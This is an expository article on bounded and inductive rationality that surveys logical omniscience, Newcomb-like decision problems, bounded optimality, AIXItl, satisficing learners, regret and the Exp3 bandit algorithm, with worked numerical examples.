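# Bounded and inductive rationality for agents that learn from rewards

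## What does decision theory assume that a limited agent cannot do?

Bounded rationality is the study of how an agent with limited time, memory and computing power chooses, and how it ought to choose. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he had proposed two years earlier that economists replace the "economic man" of their models with a chooser that has the information and computing capacity of real organisms. Economic man foresees the consequences of every option and can solve any optimisation problem. Much of the work that followed concerns human beings. A more mathematical branch concerns agents of any kind, including computer programs, that make repeated decisions, receive a reward each time and must learn from those rewards to choose well. Researchers have proposed several exact standards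 for such an agent because the ordinary theory of rational choice does not cover an agent that has not finished thinking.

### Expected utility and logical omniscience

In the ordinary theory a rational agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. If a gamble P leads to outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is

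V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and the agent takes the gamble with the largest sum. For someone who values every euro equally, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5; raise the chance of losing to two thirds and the value drops to zero. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that the rule follows from conditions on preference that look modest. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles, without going round in circles. Given a good, a middling and a bad gamble, some mixture of the good and the bad must be exactly as attractive to it as the middling one. And mixing the same third gamble into two others, at the same odds, must not reverse their order. An agent whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if it were maximising such a sum.

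In Bayesian decision theory, which Leonard Savage developed in a 1954 book, probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. These must obey the laws of probability, and the agent revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. This works well for uncertainty about the world, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, but badly for what MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, calls deductive uncertainty, where the agent already has all the information that settles the question and lacks only the reasoning.

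Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A limited agent cannot always obey even this one law. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies it to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement logically implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that obeys the law must then be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

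Philosophers call the underlying assumption logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. Jaakko Hintikka identified the problem in 1962 in the formal logic of knowledge. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) notes that the standard models in that field treat agents as perfect reasoners, which no actual reasoner comes close to being. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the example of a person who knows the rules of chess but not whether White can force a win.

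The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability depends on this assumption, so it is more than a harmless idealisation. The argument uses a "Dutch book", a set of bets that an agent with incoherent beliefs will accept one by one and that together lose it money whatever happens. Garrabrant and colleagues report the philosopher Ellery Eells's point that a bookmaker can build such a set just by knowing one logical fact that the agent does not. By this test, an agent that has not proved a theorem counts as irrational.

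### A bet on a digit of π

In a 1967 paper, Savage illustrated this difficulty in his own theory with a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if doing so costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to a paradox, but could not prove it.

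*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) turns the example into a choice between two options. One pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. The 314 trillion decimal digits of π that became available to the public in March 2026 (Eurasia Review, *Pi*, 2026) are equivalent to roughly 10¹⁵ binary digits, so the digit in the bet lies about 10⁸⁵ times further out. Oesterheld and colleagues know of no result on whether anyone can guess the n-th digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

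Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should compute the digit, take the first option if it is a 1, and otherwise take the 0.6. This advice is correct but useless to an agent that cannot compute the digit. Most people would instead treat the digit as a coin toss, value the first option at 0.5, and take the 0.6 because it is more. The theory does not allow this calculation. Whether the digit is a 1 is a mathematical fact, so an omniscient agent gives it probability 0 or 1 and values the option at 0 or 1 rather than 0.5.

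The intuition depends on no one with the agent's resources being able to predict the digits better than chance. Mathematicians suspect that every block of decimal digits appears in π as often as it would by chance, but they have not proved even that. A theory of limited agents should therefore imply that if the agent cannot predict the digits, it should take the 0.6.

Several people have tried to fix the Bayesian account. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that the agent imagine an accomplice who knows the digit and describes it incompletely; the agent can then be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that this changes what the agent is uncertain about. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane kept omniscience as the ideal and measured how far an agent's probabilities fall short of it. Others would apply the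 law about implications only after the agent has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open which probability the agent should hold until then. An agent that has to bet before it finds a proof needs that probability.

An agent may have a perfect description of a problem and still be unable to work out the best choice. Digits of π are a clean example because computation is the only obstacle, but the same difficulty arises in finding the shortest route through many cities, planning against an opponent in a board game and judging whether a cipher is safe.

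### When the reward depends on the chooser

A fast enough computer could calculate any given digit of π, but no computer would help with the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Oesterheld and colleagues use this problem to show that logical omniscience can be contradictory as well as unrealistic. The agent is a program that chooses between two options. Option a₀ pays 1/2 for certain. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses a₀, and 0 otherwise.

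Suppose a logically omniscient agent faces this offer and always takes the option it knows to be worth more. Suppose also that it chooses deterministically, so its program always gives the same answer to the same problem. The output of a deterministic program on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the product of two numbers. The agent knows all such facts, so it knows what its program will choose before it chooses.

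If the program will choose a₀, then a₁ is worth 1. The agent knows this and takes a₁, because 1 is more than the 1/2 it would get from a₀, which contradicts the assumption. If the program will choose a₁, then a₁ is worth 0. The agent knows this too and takes a₀, which is again a contradiction. Since a₀ and a₁ are the only options, an agent with all the properties just listed cannot exist, however much computing power it has.

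No agent ever collects the reward of 1, because taking a₁ makes the condition for paying it false. An agent that takes a₁ gets 0 and one that takes a₀ gets 1/2, so the problem is easy if we compare the rewards agents actually receive. The contradiction arises because the agent values a₁ on the assumption that its program outputs a₀, then proposes to take a₁ anyway. The agent could escape this particular argument by using a coin that the environment cannot predict, but rationality would then depend on having such a coin.

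An agent that knows what it will choose may be unable to value its other options, even when nobody has set out to frustrate it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. A common way to value an option uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes the option, which is calculated by dividing by the probability that the agent takes it. If the agent knows it will take the ten, it gives probability zero to taking the five. Calculating the value of the five then requires dividing by zero, so the agent cannot compare the two bills.

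The best-known decision problem in which someone has predicted the agent's choice comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and philosophers have argued over it since 1969. A being offers an agent two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. The being, whose predictions are extremely accurate, has already put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. One argument for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed, so taking both brings $1,000 more whatever box B holds. The argument for taking only box B is that an agent who does so can expect to find the million there, while an agent who takes both can expect about $1,000.

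The Simplified Adversarial Offer is a Newcomb-like problem, which means that its rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice or policy. It is based on a scenario in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), where a seller puts money into whichever boxes she predicts a buyer will not take. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that she can predict the buyer perfectly if the buyer is a deterministic program and she has its source code. Ordinary games have some of the same structure in milder form. Each player is part of the other's environment, reasons about what the other will do, and may gain by doing what the other does not expect.

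### Why a single decision is too little to go on

Oesterheld and colleagues state flatly that no theory can work out, for arbitrary problems, the best choice an agent can make within its limits, such as a particular computer and ten hours to use it. Similarly, no theory could give the right odds for a bet with a colleague on an unproved conjecture. Two arguments make the claim plausible.

MacFie notes that for a question with a single instance, the best output is the true answer. In the digit bet, one of the two programs "take the digit" and "take the 0.6" is perfect, and either runs in an instant. The best use of ten hours is therefore to run the right program and leave almost all of the time unused. But identifying the right program requires knowing the digit, so this standard still assumes omniscience, now in whoever applies it rather than in the agent.

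The other argument is adapted from the Simplified Adversarial Offer. For any program M that always answers within ten hours, we can construct a problem with two options whose rule is to run M on that same problem, then give a reward of 1 for the option M leaves and 0 for the option it takes. M gets 0, while a one-line program that names the other option gets 1. So whichever program is best on every problem according to a theory, a trivial program does better on at least one.

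Aaronson suggests asking which infinite families of questions an agent can answer quickly, rather than which individual answers it should know. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591, although the same fact answers both questions. Treating each question as a member of a family explains the difference, because a person can know a fast method for multiplying without knowing one for factoring. Aaronson concedes that this approach has a weakness, since the same question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard as a question about large numbers in general but trivial as a question about numbers that end in 0. To answer a question quickly, the agent must have a fast method for some family and recognise that the question belongs to it.

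An agent that faces a long sequence of decisions can discover such things by trial, which is why the theories of bounded inductive rationality concern learning. If an agent cannot predict remote digits of π with the resources it has, these theories require it to learn to treat them as flips of a fair coin, though it need not do so from the first digit.

### The repeated setting

The agent acts in rounds t = 1, 2, 3, and so on. In each round it faces a decision problem, which is a finite set of options, chooses one, and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The options may differ from round to round and may depend on what the agent did earlier. In this form, the digit bet becomes a choice in round t between a reward equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of π and a sure reward x_t, which varies from round to round. From round 333 onwards, the digits lie beyond the 10¹⁰⁰-th. The agent has limited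 computation, but the environment, which calculates the rewards, does not.

The agent sees only the reward of the option it took. This is called bandit feedback, after a gambler at a row of slot machines who learns only what the machine he plays pays. Most of the mathematical literature on bandits assumes that the other machines would have paid definite amounts, which the gambler doesn't see. Oesterheld and colleagues instead leave the rewards of untaken options undefined. The Simplified Adversarial Offer shows why, since the contradiction there came from the reward a₁ would supposedly have given an agent that took a₀.

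The theory also assumes a myopic agent, which tries to get the highest reward in the present round, whatever the effect on later rounds. This keeps the theory simple but excludes any problem in which the agent ought to accept less reward now to have better options later.

The agent learns by considering rules for choosing, which the theory calls hypotheses. For each round, a hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it. "Always take the sure amount x_t, and expect x_t" is a hypothesis for the digit bets. Nobody can consider every possible rule, so in each theory the agent is judged relative to a fixed class of rules. Oesterheld and colleagues mention the classes of all computable rules, all three-layer neural networks and all programs of eight megabytes. They usually choose the class of efficiently computable rules, which run in time O(g(t)) for some fixed function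 g that never decreases. This means that for each rule there is a constant C such that, from some round on, the rule needs at most C · g(t) steps in round t. If g(t) = t, for instance, the limit in round 2,000 is twice the limit in round 1,000. The limit may grow with t because later problems may be larger, but the steps needed can grow faster. For example, any method that takes about 2^t steps to find the 2^t-th digit of π soon exceeds every limit of the form C · t.

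The constant C can be arbitrarily large. Aaronson gives chess as an example. Perfect play on an ordinary board would take about 10⁶⁰ steps, and because that number is fixed, the definition counts a rule that plays perfect chess as efficient. It counts perfect play as inefficient only when the size of the board can grow.

A typical guarantee holds "on average in the limit". Let b_t be a benchmark for round t, such as the sure amount on offer. The guarantee is that for every margin ε > 0, there is a round after which the agent's average reward so far never falls more than ε below the average benchmark. This rules out for ever losing a tenth of a point per round, or a fixed amount in one round out of every hundred. It allows a million bad rounds at the start, because their weight in the average shrinks towards zero. It also allows mistakes to continue for ever if they become rare enough. An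 agent that errs only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has made a thousand mistakes by round 1,000,000, but its average loss is then at most 0.001 and still falling.

Such a guarantee also doesn't specify the round after which the margin holds. That round may be later than any actual agent will reach, and the guarantee implies nothing about how the agent will do in the next round. Aaronson gives the standard reply to such complaints, that absurdly large constants are possible but rare in practice, so a result about the limit deserves some weight until someone shows that the constants are too large for it to be useful. This reply rests on experience with algorithms in general, so it has to be justified separately for each learning rule.

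Repeating a decision also does not settle which benchmark to use. An environment that can run the agent's program can assign a reward of 1 to the untaken option in every round, so an agent that had to match the untaken option would fail every time. Regret, the most common measure in the study of bandits, compares the agent with the best fixed option or adviser, given the rewards as they were set. The criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues instead requires the agent to test any rule whose estimated reward keeps exceeding what the agent expects to get, and it uses only rewards that the agent has received.

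## Is rationality a property of a decision, a program or a learning process?

In ordinary decision theory, rationality is a property of each individual decision. Some computer scientists treat it as a property of the program that makes the decisions. In a theory where agents are judged by their average reward over many rounds, it is a property of how the agent learns. All three views can be stated exactly for agents with limited computation, and they differ mostly in what someone has to know before the agent starts.

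### Decisions with a price on thinking

Savage wanted to allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty for it from the value of the outcome. If option x is worth U(x) and the penalty for working out its worth is C(x), the agent maximises U(x) − C(x). Russell and Subramanian recount in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality, to distinguish it from the "type I" rationality of an agent whose thinking takes no time or effort.

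Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) object in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that this starts a regress. Maximising U(x) − C(x) also takes computation, which C(x) does not include. An agent that subtracts a penalty for that computation too has a third problem to solve, and each problem is typically harder than the last. For example, a type II chess player with one minute per move examines the lines of play that lead to the best move a minute's search can find, but working out which lines those are may take far more than a minute.

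Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, avoid the regress by assuming that the player already knows the best program from experience or analysis. Running a program can therefore lower the player's payoff, but finding the best one does not. Their opening example is a bet on whether a random odd number with n binary digits is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. If computation is free, the player should work out the answer however long the number is, but otherwise only when doing so costs less than the extra $1 earned by answering correctly.

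In the formal version, a "Bayesian machine game", each player picks a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a program) instead of an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine and input, and this number may represent running time, memory, program length or random bits used. The player's utility depends on these numbers, the inputs and the actions. Suppose that the number in the bet has about 100 binary digits and that any program running for two or more units of time costs $2. Printing a fixed answer takes one unit, and testing for primality takes more than two. A program that tests for primality therefore earns $2 − $2 = $0. About one in 35 odd numbers of that size is prime, so a program that always prints "composite" loses about $27 per bet on average. The best choice is to decline the bet, which earns $1.

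Declining is best on average over the possible numbers, but not for every number. If the number happens to be prime, a program that prints "prime" without looking earns $2. In an ordinary game, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each input that can occur, because the player can match actions to inputs without any computation. Here, the player must compute to tell the inputs apart. So although Halpern and Pass set out to account for the thinking behind a decision, they evaluate a program's performance over a range of inputs.

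Penalising players for computation can also remove a game's equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one per player, from which nobody gains by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for a program that always makes the same move and 2 for one that randomises. Against any given opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as any mixture before the penalty, and its penalty is smaller, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one would gain by changing, so this version of the game has no equilibrium.

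The result doesn't depend on an explicit penalty for randomness. A program that tosses a fair coin at most T times can produce only probabilities of the form m/2^T, so it can't play each move with probability exactly 1/3. If the first 10,000 steps carry no penalty but later ones do, there is again no exact equilibrium. But there is a very good approximate one, in which each player tosses coins until the results determine a move, and plays rock if 10,000 tosses haven't determined one. Halpern and Pass also prove that equilibria exist under certain natural conditions, such as when randomisation carries no penalty.

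Penalising players for using memory can make behaviour rational that the ordinary theory rules out. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout, because there is no reason to cooperate in the last round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. But if memory use is penalised and later rewards count for less, "tit for tat" (cooperate first, then copy the other player's previous move) becomes an equilibrium in a long enough game. To exploit it by defecting at the end, a player would have to keep count of the rounds, and the penalty for the extra memory would exceed the discounted gain.

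This flexibility is also a weakness. Halpern and Pass concede that almost any behaviour is rational if the alternatives carry large enough penalties. They reply that people do keep to strategies they know to be inferior because switching is a nuisance. That is a fair defence of the model as a description of people, but the model works as a standard for an agent only if something other than the agent's behaviour determines the penalties.

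Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress differently. Their agent never calculates what its thinking costs. It deliberates until something interrupts it, and an outside observer can describe the result as a compromise between utility and effort. Let Q(x) be the probability that the agent would pick option x before deliberating, and P(x) the probability afterwards. The agent behaves as if it chose P to maximise

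F[P] = Σₓ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far deliberation has moved the probabilities, and the positive number α determines how heavily that change is penalised. With α near zero the agent hardly departs from Q, and with a very large α it comes close to ordinary maximisation. If Q is spread evenly over a million options, settling on a single one incurs a penalty of about 20/α, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. The agent would need a million random draws on average to hit that option, so the penalty grows with the logarithm of the search's average length and does not depend on how many steps any program takes. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), an earlier presentation of the approach, left the connection with computing time and memory to future work.

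### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian apply the standard of optimality to programs because programs are what a designer controls. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments with a probability for each. Let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected utility of what happens when program l runs on M. A bounded-optimal agent runs a program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all l in L.

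Perfect rationality would require an agent to achieve the highest value of any function from observations to actions, including functions that no program on the machine M could compute in time. Under bounded optimality, a slow program's delays count against it. For example, a chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out is given the value of a lost game.

Such a program always exists when L is finite. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score under tournament rules. This holds even though some adversarial problem defeats any given program, because the standard is the best average over a stated set of environments, not the best result in each.

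Russell and Subramanian could not identify the best chess program, so they worked out the simpler case of a machine that sorts mail. It reads the postcode on a letter and must send the letter to a bin, or reject it, before the next one arrives. The designer has a list of procedures for reading postcodes, each with a known running time and a known chance of being right. A program is a sequence of these procedures. When the next letter is about to arrive, the machine acts on the output of the most reliable procedure it has completed.

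If the time available is known, the best program is the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time. Suppose instead that the deadline is uncertain and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, and that three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The most accurate one finishes in time in only 30% of cases, so running it alone gives an expected quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the middle one alone gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the quickest procedure before the middle one provides a fallback but delays the better answer, and in this example the two effects cancel, leaving the expected quality at 0.25.

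When there are more procedures to choose from, running a sequence of them can be strictly better than running any single one. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter with 40 neural networks, whose accuracy rose with running time t as 1 − e^(−0.9t). At about six letters a minute, where both designs did best, the optimal sequence achieved about 7% more utility than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's performance hardly changed when letters arrived more irregularly. An algorithm finds the optimal sequence in time proportional to n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total running time.

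Designing the mail-sorter is tractable because the designer knows the procedures, their accuracy and the distribution of arrival times, and considers only programs of one simple form. For chess on an eight-megabyte computer, the definition guarantees that a best program exists but doesn't help anyone find it. Russell and Subramanian show that a separate learning algorithm can supply part of what the mail-sorter's designer needs. If the algorithm finds procedures within ε of the best for their running times and estimates their quality to within δ, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2δ. The algorithm runs outside the agent, and its training letters must come from the same unchanging distribution as the letters to be sorted. Russell and Subramanian leave open what bounded optimality requires of an agent that learns while it operates.

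They also propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in speed. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be the same machine running k times faster. Program l meets the standard if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every rival program l′ and every n > n₀.

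A single k must work against all rival programs. The definition speeds up the machine rather than extending the deadline because these programs control when their own computation stops.

The slack makes it possible to build one program for many deadlines. The combined program runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. If the deadline turns out to be t seconds, the first program in the series designed for at least t seconds takes less than 2t seconds, and all the earlier ones together take less than another 2t. A machine four times faster therefore finishes them all by the deadline, with an answer at least as good as the best program for that deadline would give on the original machine. The designer does not need to know the deadline in advance, but still has to supply the best program for each fixed deadline in the series.

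### Programs that must prove their worth

The time-bounded agent AIXItl automates the search for a program. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) derives it from AIXI, an ideal agent that takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. No computer can calculate the resulting expectations, so AIXItl instead selects among programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per round.

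In each round, every competing program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. The program with the highest estimate wins, so without some control a program could win just by printing a large number. Hutter therefore admits only programs with a proof that they never overestimate their reward. In every round and after every possible history, a program's estimate must be no higher than its expected reward under AIXI's own probabilities.

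The agent first generates every string of l_P bits and checks whether it encodes a proof that some program satisfies this condition. It keeps the programs for which it finds proofs and discards those longer than l bits. In each round, the agent runs all the remaining programs on the history so far, stopping any that exceeds t steps and setting its claim to zero. It then takes the action of the program with the highest claim, which may be a different program each round, and observes the result and the reward.

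Hutter proves that AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits on program length (l), time (t) and proof length (l_P). The set-up takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, and each round takes on the order of 2^l · t. A program length limit of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, allows about 10³⁰ programs. The set-up normally takes even more steps, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

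Even with that much computation, the guarantee covers only programs that come with a proof of their merits. A program may act well yet have no short proof, or no proof at all. Changing programs between rounds may also do harm, since the new winner must continue from a situation that another program created. The criterion of bounded inductive rationality keeps the contest of promises but tests the promises by experience instead of by proof.

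### Learning what to settle for

Herbert Simon proposed satisficing as an alternative to maximising. The agent examines options until it finds one that reaches its aspiration level, a threshold for what is good enough, and takes that one. This requires neither a search through programs nor a list of probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon was motivated by the effort that doing better would take, which makes exhaustive analysis infeasible in chess.

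The threshold is hard to set because the agent will accept a poor option if it is too low and will never be satisfied if it is too high. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) let the agent adjust the threshold as it learns. The agent repeatedly chooses from the same finite set of options under bandit feedback, and each option's rewards are independent draws from a fixed, unknown distribution.

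In round t, with aspiration level H_t, the agent gives each option i the score

U(i, t) = Σ (x_j − H_t),

where the sum runs over the earlier rounds j in which it took option i and received x_j. An untried option scores 0. The agent takes the option with the highest score. An option whose average reward exceeds the aspiration level gains score with use, so the agent stays with it. One that falls short loses score each time, and eventually another option overtakes it.

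Gilboa and Schmeidler call an aspiration level realistic if it moves towards the best average reward the agent has had from any option:

H_t = αH_(t−1) + (1 − α)X_t,

where X_t is that best average and α lies between 0 and 1. Realism alone is not enough. Suppose that one option always pays 0.4 and another always pays 0.7, and that the agent starts with an aspiration level of 0.3 and happens to try the poorer option first. It is satisfied. Its aspiration level climbs towards 0.4 without ever passing it, and the agent never tries the other option.

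The agent must also be ambitious, for example by starting with a high level, so that every option is disappointing at first and the agent has to try them all. For any given distributions and any ε > 0, there is a starting level high enough that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the share of rounds in which the agent takes a best option tends to 1. The required level depends on the distributions, which the agent doesn't know.

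The other form avoids this dependence. In certain rounds, which become rarer and rarer but never stop, the agent sets its aspiration level a fixed amount h above the best average so far. In the example, with h = 0.1, the level jumps to 0.5, the option paying 0.4 gets a negative score, and the agent tries the other option and finds that it pays 0.7. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that with this rule the share of rounds spent on the best options tends to 1 with probability 1, whatever the distributions and the starting level. An agent that is ambitious but not realistic also fails to learn to favor the best options. If its aspiration level stays far above every reward, all options look about equally bad and it takes them about equally often.

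The proof relies on the agent having finitely many options and treating them as unrelated. With infinitely many, an ambitious agent may keep trying new ones forever. To avoid this, the agent could apply its experience with one option to similar ones, just as a shop that has tried a price of $20 has some idea how $20.01 would do. The optimality result then fails in general, as Guerdjikova (2008) shows in *Case-based learning with different similarity functions*. For one family of similarity functions, the agent ends up choosing only options at the extremes of the range. Guerdjikova restores the result by changing both the similarity function and the rule for adjusting the aspiration level.

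### The digit bet under each standard

When an agent must choose between a reward that depends on a remote digit of π and a sure 0.6, penalizing computation explains why it should not calculate the digit, but not why it should value the uncertain reward at 0.5. Halpern and Pass's method yields that value if the position of the digit is random, but not for one fixed digit, where the best program again just outputs the better option.

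Bounded optimality has the same trouble with a single bet, but it gives the sensible answer over a long list of bets. If no program on the machine can predict the digits, and they average 0.5, the best program takes the sure amount whenever it is above 0.5. The standard applies to a program's actual performance, including every delay and error. But to use it, the designer must know that no program on the machine can predict the digits.

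AIXItl replaces the designer's knowledge with an explicit procedure, but its requirement that programs never overrate themselves is too strict for this problem. Suppose the history shows that one option gives binary digits of π as rewards. AIXI's probabilities ignore computing time, so they put the next digit's value close to 0 or close to 1. A program that cannot compute the digit and claims 0.5 for taking it overrates itself whenever the digit is 0. To be sure of avoiding this, it must claim almost nothing, so AIXItl will instead follow a program that takes a sure 0.1, even though the digits average 0.5. A requirement that claims be accurate on average would allow the program to claim 0.5.

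A case-based learner needs no theory of π and very little computation. If the digits behave like independent coin tosses and the sure amount is always 0.6, it learns to take the sure amount in almost every round. But the decision has to recur, and the guarantee holds only in the limit. The learner also compares options rather than rules for choosing among them. If the sure amount alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, always taking the digit and always taking the sure amount both average 0.5. Taking the sure amount when it is 0.6 and switching to the digit when it is 0.4 averages 0.55, but an agent has to track the rewards of rules as well as options to discover this.

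## What does it mean for a learner to have no regret?

The usual benchmark for an agent that tracks the rewards of options or rules is the total reward that the best single option or rule would have earned over the same rounds. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of that total. This benchmark requires no assumption about how the rewards arise, and simple programs can meet it if they randomize their choices.

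### Regret and Hannan consistency

Suppose there are K options, and let xᵢ(t) be the reward of option i in round t. The environment fixes all these numbers, each between 0 and 1, before the first round. They may follow any pattern or none. If r_t is the reward the learner receives in round t, its regret after T rounds is

R(T) = maxᵢ Σ xᵢ(t) − Σ r_t,

where both sums run from round 1 to round T. If one option would have earned 6,000 over 10,000 rounds, the other 5,000, and the learner earned 5,800, its regret is 200, or 0.02 per round.

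A learner is Hannan consistent if, whatever the rewards, R(T)/T tends to zero with probability 1 as T grows. A learner that switches well can beat every fixed option, which makes its regret negative, and it also counts as consistent. The property is named after James Hannan, who studied it in 1957.

Having no regret is a modest standard when the learner is compared only with the best single option. Suppose one option pays 1 in odd rounds and the other pays 1 in even rounds. Either option alone averages 1/2, so a learner that averages 1/2 has no regret, although it could have earned 1 in every round by alternating. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) explains that no learner can keep its regret small against every possible sequence of options, but it gives a guarantee that weakens as the sequence changes option more often. With K options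 and T rounds, one of the paper's algorithms has expected regret of order √(SKT ln(KT)) against any sequence made of at most S stretches, each with a single option. This is useful if S is small, but not if the sequence changes option in almost every round.

Regret has a simple meaning only if the rewards of the options don't depend on what the learner did earlier (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012, *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*).

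### Why a deterministic learner fails

A deterministic learner cannot be Hannan consistent, even when the environment fixes the rewards in advance, because someone can run the learner's program ahead of time and reward only options that it will not take. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) gives an example with a reward of 1 on option 2 whenever the learner will take option 1, and on option 1 otherwise. The learner gets no reward in any of the T rounds, but at least one of the two options has a reward of 1 in at least half of them, so the regret is at least T/2.

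The Simplified Adversarial Offer works in the same way. Option a₀ pays 1/2, and a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that takes a₀ gets 1/2 when a₁ was set at 1, and one that takes a₁ gets 0 when a₀ would have paid 1/2, so either way it falls 1/2 short of the better option in every round.

The agent does somewhat better when measured against the best fixed option, but it still fails. If it takes a₀ in a share f of the rounds, it averages f/2. With the same rewards, always taking a₀ would have averaged 1/2, and always taking a₁ would have averaged f. The agent falls short of the larger of these by at least 1/4 per round, with the smallest gap at f = 1/2.

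The agent can avoid this problem by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two options. Suppose the environment predicts the choice by running the agent's program with a separate toss. Then a₁ gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, so both options have an average reward of 1/2. The agent's own choice has the same average, so its expected regret against either option is zero.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that an agent can achieve Hannan consistency if it has a source of noise independent of its decision problems. They think artificial agents almost always have such a source, since a predictor would need not only the source code but also the exact state of the machine and of every random input. But they do not want a theory of rational choice to depend on this, because an agent without such a source is easy to imagine. Their own criterion does not require an agent to randomise.

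### How Exp3 learns from one reward at a time

Randomising helps only if the learner also finds out which options are good, but it sees only one reward per round. Auer and colleagues' algorithm Exp3 gives each option i a weight wᵢ that starts at 1. It has one parameter, γ, between 0 and 1, and repeats four steps.

1. The learner gives option i the probability pᵢ = (1 − γ)wᵢ/W + γ/K, where W is the sum of all the weights.
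2. It draws an option with these probabilities and receives a reward r.
3. It estimates that the option it drew was worth x̂ = r/p, where p is the probability with which it drew that option. It estimates every other option at 0.
4. It multiplies the weight of the option it drew by exp(γx̂/K) and leaves the other weights alone.

If two options have weights 3 and 1, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. With γ = 0.1, mixing in the γ/K term makes the probabilities 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.725 and 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.275. If the learner draws the second option and receives a reward of 0.55, the estimated reward is 0.55/0.275 = 2, so the second weight rises from 1 to e^0.1, about 1.105. In the next round, the probability of the second option is about 0.292.

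An estimate of 2 looks absurd for a reward that can't exceed 1, but it is right on average. Before the draw, there was a probability of 0.275 that the estimate for the second option would be 2 and a probability of 0.725 that it would be 0. The expected estimate was 0.275 × 2 = 0.55, exactly the option's reward. In general, an option with reward x and probability p has the expected estimate

p · (x/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = x.

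This holds for every option in every round, including the options the learner did not take. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. If the learner added up the raw rewards instead, an option would get a low total just because the learner rarely took it, and the learner would then take it even less often.

But the division makes the estimates vary widely. An option with a probability of 0.01 gets an estimate of 0 in about 99 rounds out of 100, and when it is chosen, a reward of 1 counts as 100. The γ/K term limits this by keeping every probability at or above 0.05 in the example, so no estimate exceeds 20. It also keeps the learner from giving up too early on an option that starts badly and improves later.

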